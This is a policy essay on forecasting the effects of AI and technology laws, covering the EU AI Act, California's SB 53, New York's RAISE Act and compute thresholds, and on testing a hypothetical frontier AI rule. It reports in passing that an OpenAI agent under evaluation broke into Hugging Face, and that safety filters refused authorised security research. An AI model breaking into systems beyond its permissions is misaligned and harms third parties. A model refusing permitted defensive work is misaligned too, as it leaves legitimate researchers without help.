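The Brier score measures a forecaster's accuracy as the average squared difference between the probability given and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Perfect forecasts score 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported a score of 0.081 for "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, and 0.101 for the best language model it had tested, GPT-4.5. Much stronger models have come out since. Superforecasters' skill seems to last, since about 70% of them kept that status from one year to the next in the American intelligence tournament of 2011 to 2015 that first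 identified them.

Forecasters with a good record on wars and elections may not do as well on technology. In 2022 the same institute asked superforecasters and subject experts how likely an AI was to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters gave it 2.3% on average, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Two companies' models reached that standard in July 2025.

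Language models can also stand in for the people a rule would affect. In 2025 a team led from Columbia University built "digital twins" of real people from their answers to hundreds of questions, then ran 19 new studies on both the twins and the people. On average, the twins' answers had a correlation of only about 0.2 with those of the people they were modeled on. Models predict group averages much better. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments, and its predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, although it exaggerated their size. It did much worse on field experiments, which measure what people do.

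That weakness matters for laws because a model that perfectly imitated the people in PwC's 2011 survey would have reproduced their mistake. They welcomed a cookie opt-in without foreseeing how tiresome it would be.

Experts also struggle to predict the results of trials, but experience helps. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos collected 126 trials by two American "nudge units", teams that test small changes to letters, forms and reminders. The changes raised take-up by 1.4 percentage points on average. Most forecasters expected more, but people who worked in such units were almost exactly right. In an earlier study by DellaVigna and Devin Pope, 208 academics predicted how hard people would work under different incentives. Their average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual ones, and widely cited professors did no better than others. A parliament could therefore learn more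 from a dozen people who have run consent trials than from one famous witness.

A conditional prediction market combines forecasts by letting people trade on an outcome in two cases, such as publishers' income if a bill passes and if it fails. The organisers cancel the trades for whichever case doesn't occur. The difference between the two prices can misstate the bill's effect. If parliament is likely to pass the bill only when publishers are already doing well, the price will be higher in the "pass" market even if the bill does nothing. In 2025 Optimism, a cryptocurrency network, used a play-money market of this kind to choose five projects for grants. The traders' picks attracted more deposits than an expert committee's, but the traders had predicted about eight times the growth that followed.

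These methods have rarely been used on laws. The British government has run an internal forecasting platform since 2020, mainly for questions about security and foreign affairs. People bet large sums on whether bills will pass, but seldom on what effects they will have. No legislature seems to have published scored forecasts of a technology law's side effects before voting on it.

### Marks of a sound warning

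A lawmaker can still check a warning without any of these tools. A sound warning explains who will do what and why it would benefit them. It cites a precedent and gives a date and a number that people can check later. Its source also has something to lose if the warning is wrong. Nvidia's 2022 filing, for example, went to investors, who can sue over misleading statements.

| Warning | Mechanism | Date | Number | Precedent | Source loses if wrong? | Outcome |
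|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of the internet, 2010 | Constant pop-ups | May 2011 | None | None | No | Did not happen |
| Plastics industry, 1974 | Plants close | None | $65–90bn | None | No | Over 200 times too high |
| Meta on Canada, 2023 | Meta blocks news | When the bill passes | None | Australia | Yes, credibility elsewhere | Happened |
| Browser signal, 2026 | More people refuse | None | €40–50bn | Apple, only partly similar | No | Open |

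Four hand-picked cases prove little, but the plastics forecast shows that a precise number can be wrong. Numbers are useful mainly because they let others redo the calculation. A precedent is harder to fake, and so is what the source stands to lose by being wrong. Lawmakers can give witnesses something to lose by asking them to forecast, on the record, something that will happen soon.

From January 2027, a new California law will require every web browser to offer an opt-out signal. Members of the European Parliament could ask Google, noyb and the advertising associations to predict now what share of Californians will have switched it on by that June, and how much advertising prices will change. Comparing the predictions with the results would show which of these groups forecasts well, possibly before Parliament and the Council agree on a final text. The results won't settle the European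 dispute, because an optional setting will attract fewer refusals than a direct question.

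## How well were the effects of existing frontier AI rules foreseen?

The EU's rules for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, began to apply in August 2025, and California's in January 2026. Enough time has passed to check some forecasts, but several of the best-known ones concern duties that lawmakers have postponed or bills that never became law.

The EU's AI Act has the most detailed record of predicted effects, because the Commission published an impact assessment with its proposal in April 2021. The Act bans a few uses of AI and applies most of its requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a lift.

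### The 2021 forecast

Officials assumed that an average AI system cost €170,000 to develop and that meeting the new requirements would cost at most about €10,000. Firms would do roughly a third of that work anyway, which left an extra €6,000 to €7,000 per system. The total came from a short formula:

yearly cost = AI investment × compliance cost as a share of investment × share of systems that are high-risk

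Officials multiplied investment of up to €65 billion in 2025 by a cost share of 4–5% and a high-risk share of 5–15% to get €100 million to €500 million. The cost share is slightly too high, since €6,000 to €7,000 is 3.5–4.1% of €170,000. The high-risk share matters far more, and officials had no count of high-risk uses to support it. They reasoned that such uses were exceptional, and noted that lawmakers had yet to decide which uses to list.

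The European Commission's own reviewers noticed the weakness. The *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) shows that they rejected a first draft in December 2020, partly because it did not make clear how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate. They passed the second draft but complained that it still gave no sources for its cost levels.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with the American technology policy institute ITIF, forecast much higher costs. According to Tech Monitor, it expected the Act to cost more than €10 billion a year by 2025 and to cut European AI investment by 20%. CEPS, the Brussels institute whose study the Commission had used, replied that this forecast applied the highest cost estimate to all AI systems, when only about 10% of them would be subject to the main duties. CEPS (2021) also assumed that share.

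The think tank had a better argument about quality management systems, the documented procedures a firm uses to control how it develops and checks its products. Setting one up can cost hundreds of thousands of euros. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021), Commission staff explain that they left this cost out because most companies making AI already had such a system. They had made a similar assumption about data protection officers in 2012. If one high-risk system in twenty came from a firm that had to spend €200,000 on quality management, the average cost per system would rise by €10,000, to more than double the official figure.

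Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, doubted the estimated share of AI systems that would count as high-risk under the AI Act. In *Request to review the Impact Assessment of the AI Act* (2022), he asked for a substitute assessment because the definition of high-risk was so broad. A year later, the German initiative appliedAI sorted 106 AI systems used in business. It classed 18% as high-risk and could not tell whether another 40% were.

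Nobody can compare these figures with actual spending, because the high-risk duties don't apply yet. The forecast of a 20% fall in investment also remains untested. But the critics have won two of the arguments. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, narrows the definition of a safety component because the old one risked making too many systems high-risk. It also extends simplified quality management from the smallest firms to all small and medium-sized ones. Niestadt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports that the Commission acknowledged in November 2025 that several compliance costs could be higher than it had estimated.

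### Choosing 10²⁵

The 2021 assessment contains no forecast of the effects of the later rules on general-purpose models. Every provider of such a model must now document it and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous capabilities, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a legal duty applies.

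Negotiators agreed on the threshold in December 2023, weeks after France, Germany and Italy had opposed binding rules for these models, partly to protect young European developers. The Commission later explained that the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the negotiators seem to have set the threshold just below the models they had in mind. An American executive order had set a threshold ten times higher that October. No published study compared the effects of the two thresholds.

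It was easy to predict that the threshold would soon cover many more models. The computation used to train the largest models had been growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the leading developer would use about 3 × 10²⁶ operations by 2025, and a developer two years behind would still exceed the threshold. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above it. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that there would be between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028.

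A fixed threshold of 10²⁵ operations can also miss important models. Training DeepSeek's V3 took only about a third of that. Lawmakers allowed for both problems. The Commission can change the threshold or classify a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a provider can argue that a model above it poses no such risk.

The most dramatic warning about the Act has not come true. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the remark within days. OpenAI signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models in 2025. Meta refused to sign but still has to obey the Act. Some companies have launched AI products later in Europe than elsewhere, though they have mostly blamed data protection and competition law. The Commission could not fine providers of general-purpose models until August 2026, so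 it is too early to judge what the Act's duties on them cost or how much they improve safety.

### Standards that arrived late

The Act describes the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are supposed to supply the technical detail in harmonised standards. A firm that follows these standards is presumed to comply. In its 2021 assessment, the Commission counted on the standards to spare small firms the work of interpreting the law themselves.

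The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a later one. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament. Many governments were also late to appoint the authorities that would enforce the rules.

In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN and CENELEC aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, when the duties would already have applied for months. The law firm CMS reports that some committee members warned the shortcut could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

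The Commission proposed in November 2025 to start the high-risk duties once standards or similar help existed, or on a final date if that came first. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The amending law took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start. Recruitment software and other stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. AI built into regulated products such as lifts has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

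The postponement has the side effect of giving firms more time to qualify for an exemption. A type of system that is already on sale when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. A recruitment program first sold to private employers in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market without meeting the requirements. Most software changes often, which limits the value of this exemption.

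### Who saw the delay coming?

Several people who worked on the standards foresaw that they would be late. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, warned in December 2024 that they might not be ready in time (*Status and challenges in the standardization of high risk requirements*, 2025). Adam Leon Smith, a standards expert, thought they were unlikely to be adopted before 2026 because the task was complex, an unusually large committee had to reach consensus, and no existing international standard covered some of the requirements. When the delay became obvious, Smith wrote that it was "not a surprise to many people involved in the work".

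Although Bitkom's members stood to gain from a postponement, the association explained the mechanism, and anyone could check it. However, its warning came after the Act had become law. During the negotiations, the Council had asked for three years between the law's entry into force and its main duties, but the final text gave two. A third year would have delayed those duties until August 2027, four months before the date lawmakers eventually chose for stand-alone systems. The governments may have been thinking more of firms' general preparations than of standards, so their request is only partial evidence of foresight.

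Lawmakers could have found the problem by checking the dates. A European standard usually takes about three years to write, so standards requested in May 2023 would have been ready in May 2026, leaving firms less than three months to apply them even if nothing had gone wrong. Lawmakers also had a recent precedent in medical devices. In March 2023, while the AI Act was being negotiated, the EU extended the transition to its new rules for these devices by several years, largely because too few approved bodies were available to check them.

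The delay was therefore foreseeable, because lawmakers had put a fixed date in the statute but left an essential part of the work to committees they did not control. Britain's plan for cookie settings had depended on browser makers in a similar way. The new dates carry the same risk, since most of the standards are still unfinished. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the EU has only given itself more time and has left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

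### From SB 1047 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

After vetoing California's SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They favoured transparency, and in September 2025 he signed a narrower law, SB 53. Its main duties fall on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 omits the duty of reasonable care that Chilson's imaginary prosecutor relied on. It also omits SB 1047's requirements for audits and a means of shutting models down. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation.

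New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the RAISE Act, which would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after agreeing with legislators on changes that removed the ban and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Opponents of SB 1047 warned that AI companies would leave California and stop releasing models openly. Like Chilson's forecasts, these warnings cannot be checked. Still, eleven months after SB 53 took effect, California's leading developers remain in the state.

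Opponents of state laws also predicted a patchwork of different rules. By late August 2026, seven states had ten frontier AI bills, four of them already law, according to disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026). But the laws in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut describe the risks from AI acting without human oversight in much the same way. Developers face more laws, as opponents expected, but the laws differ less than opponents feared.

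| Rule | Predicted and happened | Predicted but has not happened | Cannot be judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Standards late, some costs above the official estimate | None that can be checked yet | Fall in AI investment |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Many more models above the threshold | OpenAI leaving Europe | Compliance cost, effect on safety |
| SB 1047 | Nothing, because of the veto | Nothing, because of the veto | All warnings |
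| SB 53 | More states with their own laws | Developers leaving California | Compliance cost, stricter filters on models |
| RAISE Act | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | All warnings |

Congress could still end this experiment by passing a federal law that overrides the state ones (pre-emption). In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI rules from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would stop states from adopting or enforcing new substantive duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. The bill had no hearing scheduled by late August, and the state laws still stand.

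### Two federal drafts under attack

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Critics object that the bill's definitions would cover systems already in use, as the libertarian magazine Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

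The sponsors respond that action is urgent. Sanders told the Senate in early December that AI was a "national emergency" and again called for both a pause and a ban, according to Newsweek's *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (2026). If the aim is to stop development before superintelligence exists, a ban has to cover earlier systems, and it would deliberately include some of today's. This is a reasonable argument for covering the most advanced models, but it doesn't justify the list of traits if the list also covers ordinary products that the sponsors don't want to ban. They could check whether it does by applying each trait to a dozen popular AI products. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Its drafters would have to distinguish this from a programmer's everyday use of AI to write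 code.

The other draft was a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, because evaluators would need no licence and the government could block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic acknowledged that this clause was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

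Criticism of the clause led to a correction while the text was still easy to change. But the wider public saw the draft only because it leaked. A company that wants to find the flaws in its own bill would do better to send it to likely opponents first.

### Effects on security research

People who test computer systems for weaknesses increasingly use AI models to do it. None of the ten state bills regulates these researchers or makes them liable, but none protects them either. disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for good-faith security research, expects an indirect effect:

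1. A law requires large developers to plan for catastrophic risks, which in most of the bills include cyberattacks.
2. The developer adds safeguards, such as filters that refuse suspicious requests.
3. The filters cannot tell a criminal from a tester whom the system's owner has authorised, so they refuse both.

The laws in force concern disasters with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, and ordinary research doesn't come close to causing harm on that scale. But developers design filters around the worst a model could do. NIST, the American standards agency, acknowledges in draft guidance that security research and criminal misuse can look alike. Among other things, it suggests giving verified organisations earlier access to models that can find vulnerabilities, which would make independent researchers wait.

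The third step has already happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When the platform's staff investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked their first attempts at analysis, so they had to use an openly available model on their own machines. The incident shows that filters can obstruct defenders, but not that state laws are to blame, because developers had such filters long before the laws. disclose.io itself calls the link to the laws an inference.

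Researchers could test this forecast soon by submitting the same authorised security tasks to the main models this month and again next spring, after the New York and Illinois laws start to apply on 1 January 2027. A rise in refusals would support the forecast, though developers may also tighten filters for other reasons, such as the release of a more capable model.

Legislators can reduce the risk with a few words. Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds what the owner has granted, which excludes authorised tests. A Michigan bill covers any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by a foundation model" and does not mention authorisation.

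### Rules that came too late or too weak

Warnings about side effects can do harm if they persuade lawmakers to drop or delay a useful rule. This error is harder to notice because people rarely complain about losing a protection they never had.

The AI Act's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn ordinary photos into fake nude images, came late. An app called DeepNude did this to pictures of women in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The proposal only required people to label deepfakes, and the 2024 law did not ban the tools. Around New Year 2026, users of Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, the Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated. The EU then added a ban to the amending law, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. An earlier ban might not have stopped Grok's users, but it would have given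 regulators a direct basis for acting against the tool.

Delaying the high-risk duties may also harm people, but the official figures do not measure this harm. The 2021 assessment listed the gains in safety and fundamental rights as "not quantifiable". When the Commission proposed its amendments, it estimated that they would save businesses up to €429.5 million a year, but it counted no losses to offset these savings. Starting the high-risk duties later accounted for €68 million to €204 million. More than half of the total, €222.75 million, came from scrapping firms' duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Parliament had added that duty after the 2021 assessment. The final law weakens the duty instead of scrapping it.

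A Dutch case gives an idea of the costs missing from the calculation. The country's tax authority wrongly accused about 26,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring program. The government promised them at least €30,000 each, or €780 million in total, which is nearly four times the highest estimate of what the delay would save. Much of the damage came from harsh rules and the officials who applied them, and the AI Act might not have prevented it. Still, if the delay allowed even one such failure, it could cost more than it saves.

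The Commission did no separate impact assessment of these amendments because it considered them technical. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* criticises the weak evidence behind them, and the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* calls the savings estimates for the wider package one-sided. Public criticism had some effect. The Commission had wanted to let providers skip registration for systems on the high-risk list that they judged to pose no significant risk. Data protection authorities, doctors and consumer groups objected, and the final law keeps a simplified registration.

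The break-in at Hugging Face allows a rough comparison between SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, and SB 53, the one he signed. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model acted on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control if it causes death or injury, or a model's deception if it materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An attack by AI agents on another company's computers fits SB 1047's description better. That bill's stricter reporting duty would not have stopped the agents, but it would probably have entitled the state to a report about them within three days.

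## How could a new frontier AI rule be tested before it takes effect?

In August 2026, a month after its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. A legislature that wanted a stricter law could check its draft with the methods described so far. Take an invented rule that resembles several real ones:

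*A developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations must test it for dangerous capabilities before release, and must report any serious incident involving it to the regulator within 72 hours.*

Suppose that lawmakers are considering this draft now, in December 2026, and want to know how it would work over the next two years.

### Counting the firms

Many of the official cost forecasts that Harrington and colleagues studied were inaccurate because they got quantities wrong, so an impact assessment should start with the number of firms the rule would cover. There is no public register of training runs, but outsiders estimate their size. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models from 12 developers that were trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Only two of them, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, had estimates above 10²⁶.

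Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which means a tenfold increase takes 17 months. If the whole industry had kept that pace, the 12 developers above 10²⁵ operations in mid-2025 would be above 10²⁶ by now. The actual number is probably lower, since one of the 12, Inflection, lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI as the largest frontier developers, and all five are very probably above 10²⁶. The rule would therefore cover between 5 and 12 firms today.

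For the next two years, officials could use Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). It projects the number of notable models from investment, chip prices, the length of training runs and how computing power was divided among past models. The table's estimate of the number of developers at the start of 2029 comes from assuming steady growth between the published figures, then dividing by 2.75, the average number of models per developer in the 2025 list.

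| Scenario | Models above 10²⁶, start of 2027 | Start of 2030 | Start of 2029, interpolated | Firms, start of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 10 | 61 | 33 | 12 |
| Median | 30 | 235 | 118 | 43 |
| Aggressive | 80 | 528 | 281 | 102 |

The last column is the least reliable because developers accumulate models over time. If each developer had five models, the median would fall from 43 firms to 24. The projection also counts a model and its later versions as one, so a law that counted every released version would cover far more models. Still, a regulator that hired staff to supervise ten firms would probably need to supervise at least twice as many within two years.

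The effect of a new rule also depends on what firms already do. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let a US government centre evaluate their models before release, so a testing duty would add little for them. Most of the extra cost would fall on firms that cross the threshold later. Officials would have to ask those firms how much it was, because nobody seems to have published a measured cost per model.

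### A threshold that ages in two ways

If the largest training run is five times the threshold when a law passes, it will be 125 times the threshold two years later. By then the law will cover many models that are no longer near the frontier.

Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same capability from less computation. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives estimates ranging from a 3-fold to a 60-fold reduction per year. The table shows how much computation a developer would need after two years to match a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today.

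| Yearly reduction | Where the estimate comes from | Operations needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | Low end of the range | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.5 times | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) | 8 × 10²⁴ |
| 16 times | MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, median | 4 × 10²³ |
| 60 times | The same MIRI analysis, weighted average | 3 × 10²² |

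The two highest figures measure how efficiently later models reach a level already reached, and the 60 depends on the analyst's subjective weights. A single yearly rate may also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains depend on scale. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold gain over ten years, but the gain for very small models may have been only 20-fold. Even at the lowest rate in the table, though, a developer in 2028 could match a model that only just exceeds the threshold today while staying well below the threshold.

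Lawmakers therefore have to decide what the threshold is for. If they want to cover whichever models are the most advanced, they should raise it about fivefold a year, to 2.5 × 10²⁷ after two years. If they want to cover every model that reaches a given level of danger, they should lower it at least threefold a year, to 1.1 × 10²⁵ or less after two years. These thresholds differ by a factor of more than 200, and nothing in the invented rule indicates which goal its drafters had.

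A relative threshold would serve the first purpose. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) finds that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest one would apply to about 15 models a year, with little change over time, though the uncertainty is wide. However, a developer can't know before training whether a rival is about to finish a much larger run. For the second purpose, computation can serve only as a first filter, which *Beyond Training* (2026) describes as the emerging position among researchers who have criticised training thresholds.

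### Reading the draft as a developer

A red team would look for each developer's cheapest way to respond to the rule. A second-rank firm might stop training at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the threshold, as Nvidia designed chips to fall just under the export limits. According to Brookings, some critics of SB 53 fear a "regulatory cliff" of this kind. Outsiders would find it hard to prove that a firm had done this. When developers publish no details, Epoch AI estimates the computation from benchmark scores, and those estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The leading firms probably wouldn't limit their training this way, because they would lose their lead.

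A developer can also move computation from pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data, to post-training, which improves its reasoning and behaviour. A rough calculation in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) suggests that new post-training methods can give the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training. OpenAI used such methods to make GPT-5 better than GPT-4.5 at many tasks. GPT-5's final training run very likely took less computation, although its development as a whole, including experiments, probably took more. The word "trains" in the draft doesn't clearly include post-training. California's law does include it, and New York's bill also covered smaller models derived from large ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). Neither wording clearly settles how to treat a small model trained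 on data generated by a large one.

Computation can also shift from training to use. A model that works longer on each question often gives better answers, so one trained below the threshold may perform like one above it. Toby Ord, in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), thinks this threatens the whole approach. Many techniques stop helping after a while, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might make poor use of 100,000 times more computation. But the capacity to run models is growing quickly. It grew 4.6 times in one year, compared with 2.6 times for raw computing capacity (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Counting computation during use toward the threshold would create a new problem, since customers decide how much to use after the model is on sale.

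A different weakness of the testing duty is that it gives a developer's lawyers a reason to prefer a few easy tests, because a test that reveals a danger may later help someone sue. Californian businesses that put up chemical warnings without testing anything responded to a similar incentive. Lawmakers could list the minimum tests or require outside testers. CSIS reports that legislators in California and New York considered compulsory outside evaluation but dropped it, while Illinois adopted it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that California has also created a voluntary scheme in which an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability. This rewards developers for testing without giving them immunity, although a careful lawyer may still advise against testing too thoroughly.

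The draft requires tests "before release", so a developer could use an untested model internally for any length of time. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during an evaluation, so a duty tied to release might not have applied. California asks large developers for a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another schedule they propose (National Law Review). A stricter change to the draft would require the tests before staff first use the model for ordinary work. That would slow research, and developers would argue about where an experiment ends and ordinary work begins.

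Finally, because the draft doesn't define "serious", a developer that fears a penalty for missing a serious incident may report everything. If 40 firms each sent ten reports a week, the regulator would receive 20,800 a year. At half an hour each, reading them would occupy about six officials full time, and an important report might go unread for some time.

### When a weak rule lowers safety

Developers may answer these criticisms by asking lawmakers to regulate the uses of AI rather than the models. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show how this approach could go wrong.

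The players are a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They move in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer brings the model to some level of safety, *a*.
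4. The specialist raises it to a final level, *b*.

Either firm can also walk away, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, the profits are:

developer's profit = ½b − a²

specialist's profit = ½b − (b − a)²

Without a rule, each firm adds 0.25 to the product's safety level, because adding more would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's safety level is then 0.5, and each firm earns 0.1875.

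Now the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing to safety because it knows the specialist must make up the whole amount. The specialist pays 0.49², or about 0.240, and receives 0.245, so it stays in the market for a profit of about 0.005. The developer earns 0.245 at no cost. Safety has fallen from 0.5 to 0.49.

That is a small loss, but a weaker rule can do more damage. Under the same equations, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lets the developer profit by doing nothing, and safety drops to the minimum. A requirement of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the developer earns more by investing as before, so the rule changes nothing. Above 0.5, the rule raises safety as long as the specialist stays in the market.

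Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak minimum has this effect however the firms split the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also show that rules for both firms can help everyone. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms could not have achieved this through promises alone, because once the developer had invested, the specialist would have gained by adding less than it promised.

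The proof assumes quadratic costs, perfect enforcement and a specialist that sees exactly how safe the developer's model is. The most important assumption is that revenue rises with safety. If customers paid nothing extra for safety, neither firm would invest in it without a rule, so a minimum could not lower it. The game also leaves out developers' worries about lawsuits and their reputation. A simulation of nearly 50,000 games in which the firms also chose the product's performance produced the same effect, but nobody has measured it in a real market.

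The invented rule binds developers, so it avoids this problem. The model is a reason to rerun the analysis if an amendment moves the testing duty to firms that build on developers' AI systems.

### Rehearsing the reports

The duty to report incidents is well suited to a trial because officials can make up incidents for developers to report. Developers that already let the government evaluate their models would be good candidates to volunteer.

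Officials could write 30 fictional incidents, some plainly serious, some trivial and some doubtful, and send them to five firms at unannounced times over three months. Each firm would decide whether each incident was reportable and, if so, file a report. The deadline would be 72 hours for a random half of the cases. The rest would use the deadlines in California's law, which Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) summarises as 24 hours when death or serious injury is imminent and 15 days otherwise. Officials would record how long each report took, how many serious incidents went unreported, and whether the staff who read the reports picked out the urgent ones.

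This gives 150 decisions, or 75 under each limit. If about half of the reports were late, the margin of error on the difference between the two limits would be about 16 percentage points either way. In practice it would be wider, because decisions by the same firm tend to be similar. The trial could show that one limit was unworkable, but it couldn't rank two reasonable ones. It would also quickly show whether the five firms understood "serious" in the same way, which may be its most useful result.

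The rehearsal can't show whether firms would report incidents that embarrassed them, because nobody gets blamed for a fictional accident. It also doesn't test whether firms would discover an incident themselves. A tougher version would have a red team stage some incidents inside a volunteer firm's systems without telling the staff who are supposed to notice them.

### Questions with dates

Forecasters could estimate the effects of the rule that the trial can't measure. A useful forecasting question has a closing date and a named source for the answer, and lawmakers should say beforehand what they would change in response to the forecast.

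| Question | Closes | Possible change to the draft |
|---|---|---|
| How many developers will have a model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's database? | 31 December 2027 | Above 20: add a revenue condition |
| Will a model trained with under 10²⁵ operations match a named 2026 frontier model on three named benchmarks? | 31 December 2027 | Probability above 50%: add a test of capability |
| If the rule passes, how many incident reports will arrive in its first six months? | Six months after it starts | Above 500: set limits by severity |
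| If the rule passes, will a developer admit to using an untested model internally for over 90 days? | One year after it starts | Probability above 20%: start the duty at internal use |

The cut-off points in the last column are arbitrary, but choosing them early makes an inconvenient forecast harder to explain away. Lawmakers can score the first two questions whether or not the bill passes. Epoch AI projected about 30 models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, which is next month, so officials could check that projection before relying on Epoch's figures for 2029.

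### Preparing for surprises

These methods would miss some effects even if all were used together. Lawmakers can limit the damage by making the rule easier to correct, though every way of doing so has drawbacks.

| Precaution | What it limits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| A threshold that the regulator can update | Covering too many firms, or missing dangerous models | Firms can plan less far ahead, lobbying returns with each update, and an official could abuse the power |
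| A review date | Mistakes that become permanent | Staff time, and a chance for opponents to weaken rules that work |
| A staged start | Mistakes that affect everyone at once | Later protection, and time to exploit exemptions |
| Measurements fixed in advance | Disputes over whether the rule worked | Money before there is any benefit, and firms that aim at the measure instead of at safety |

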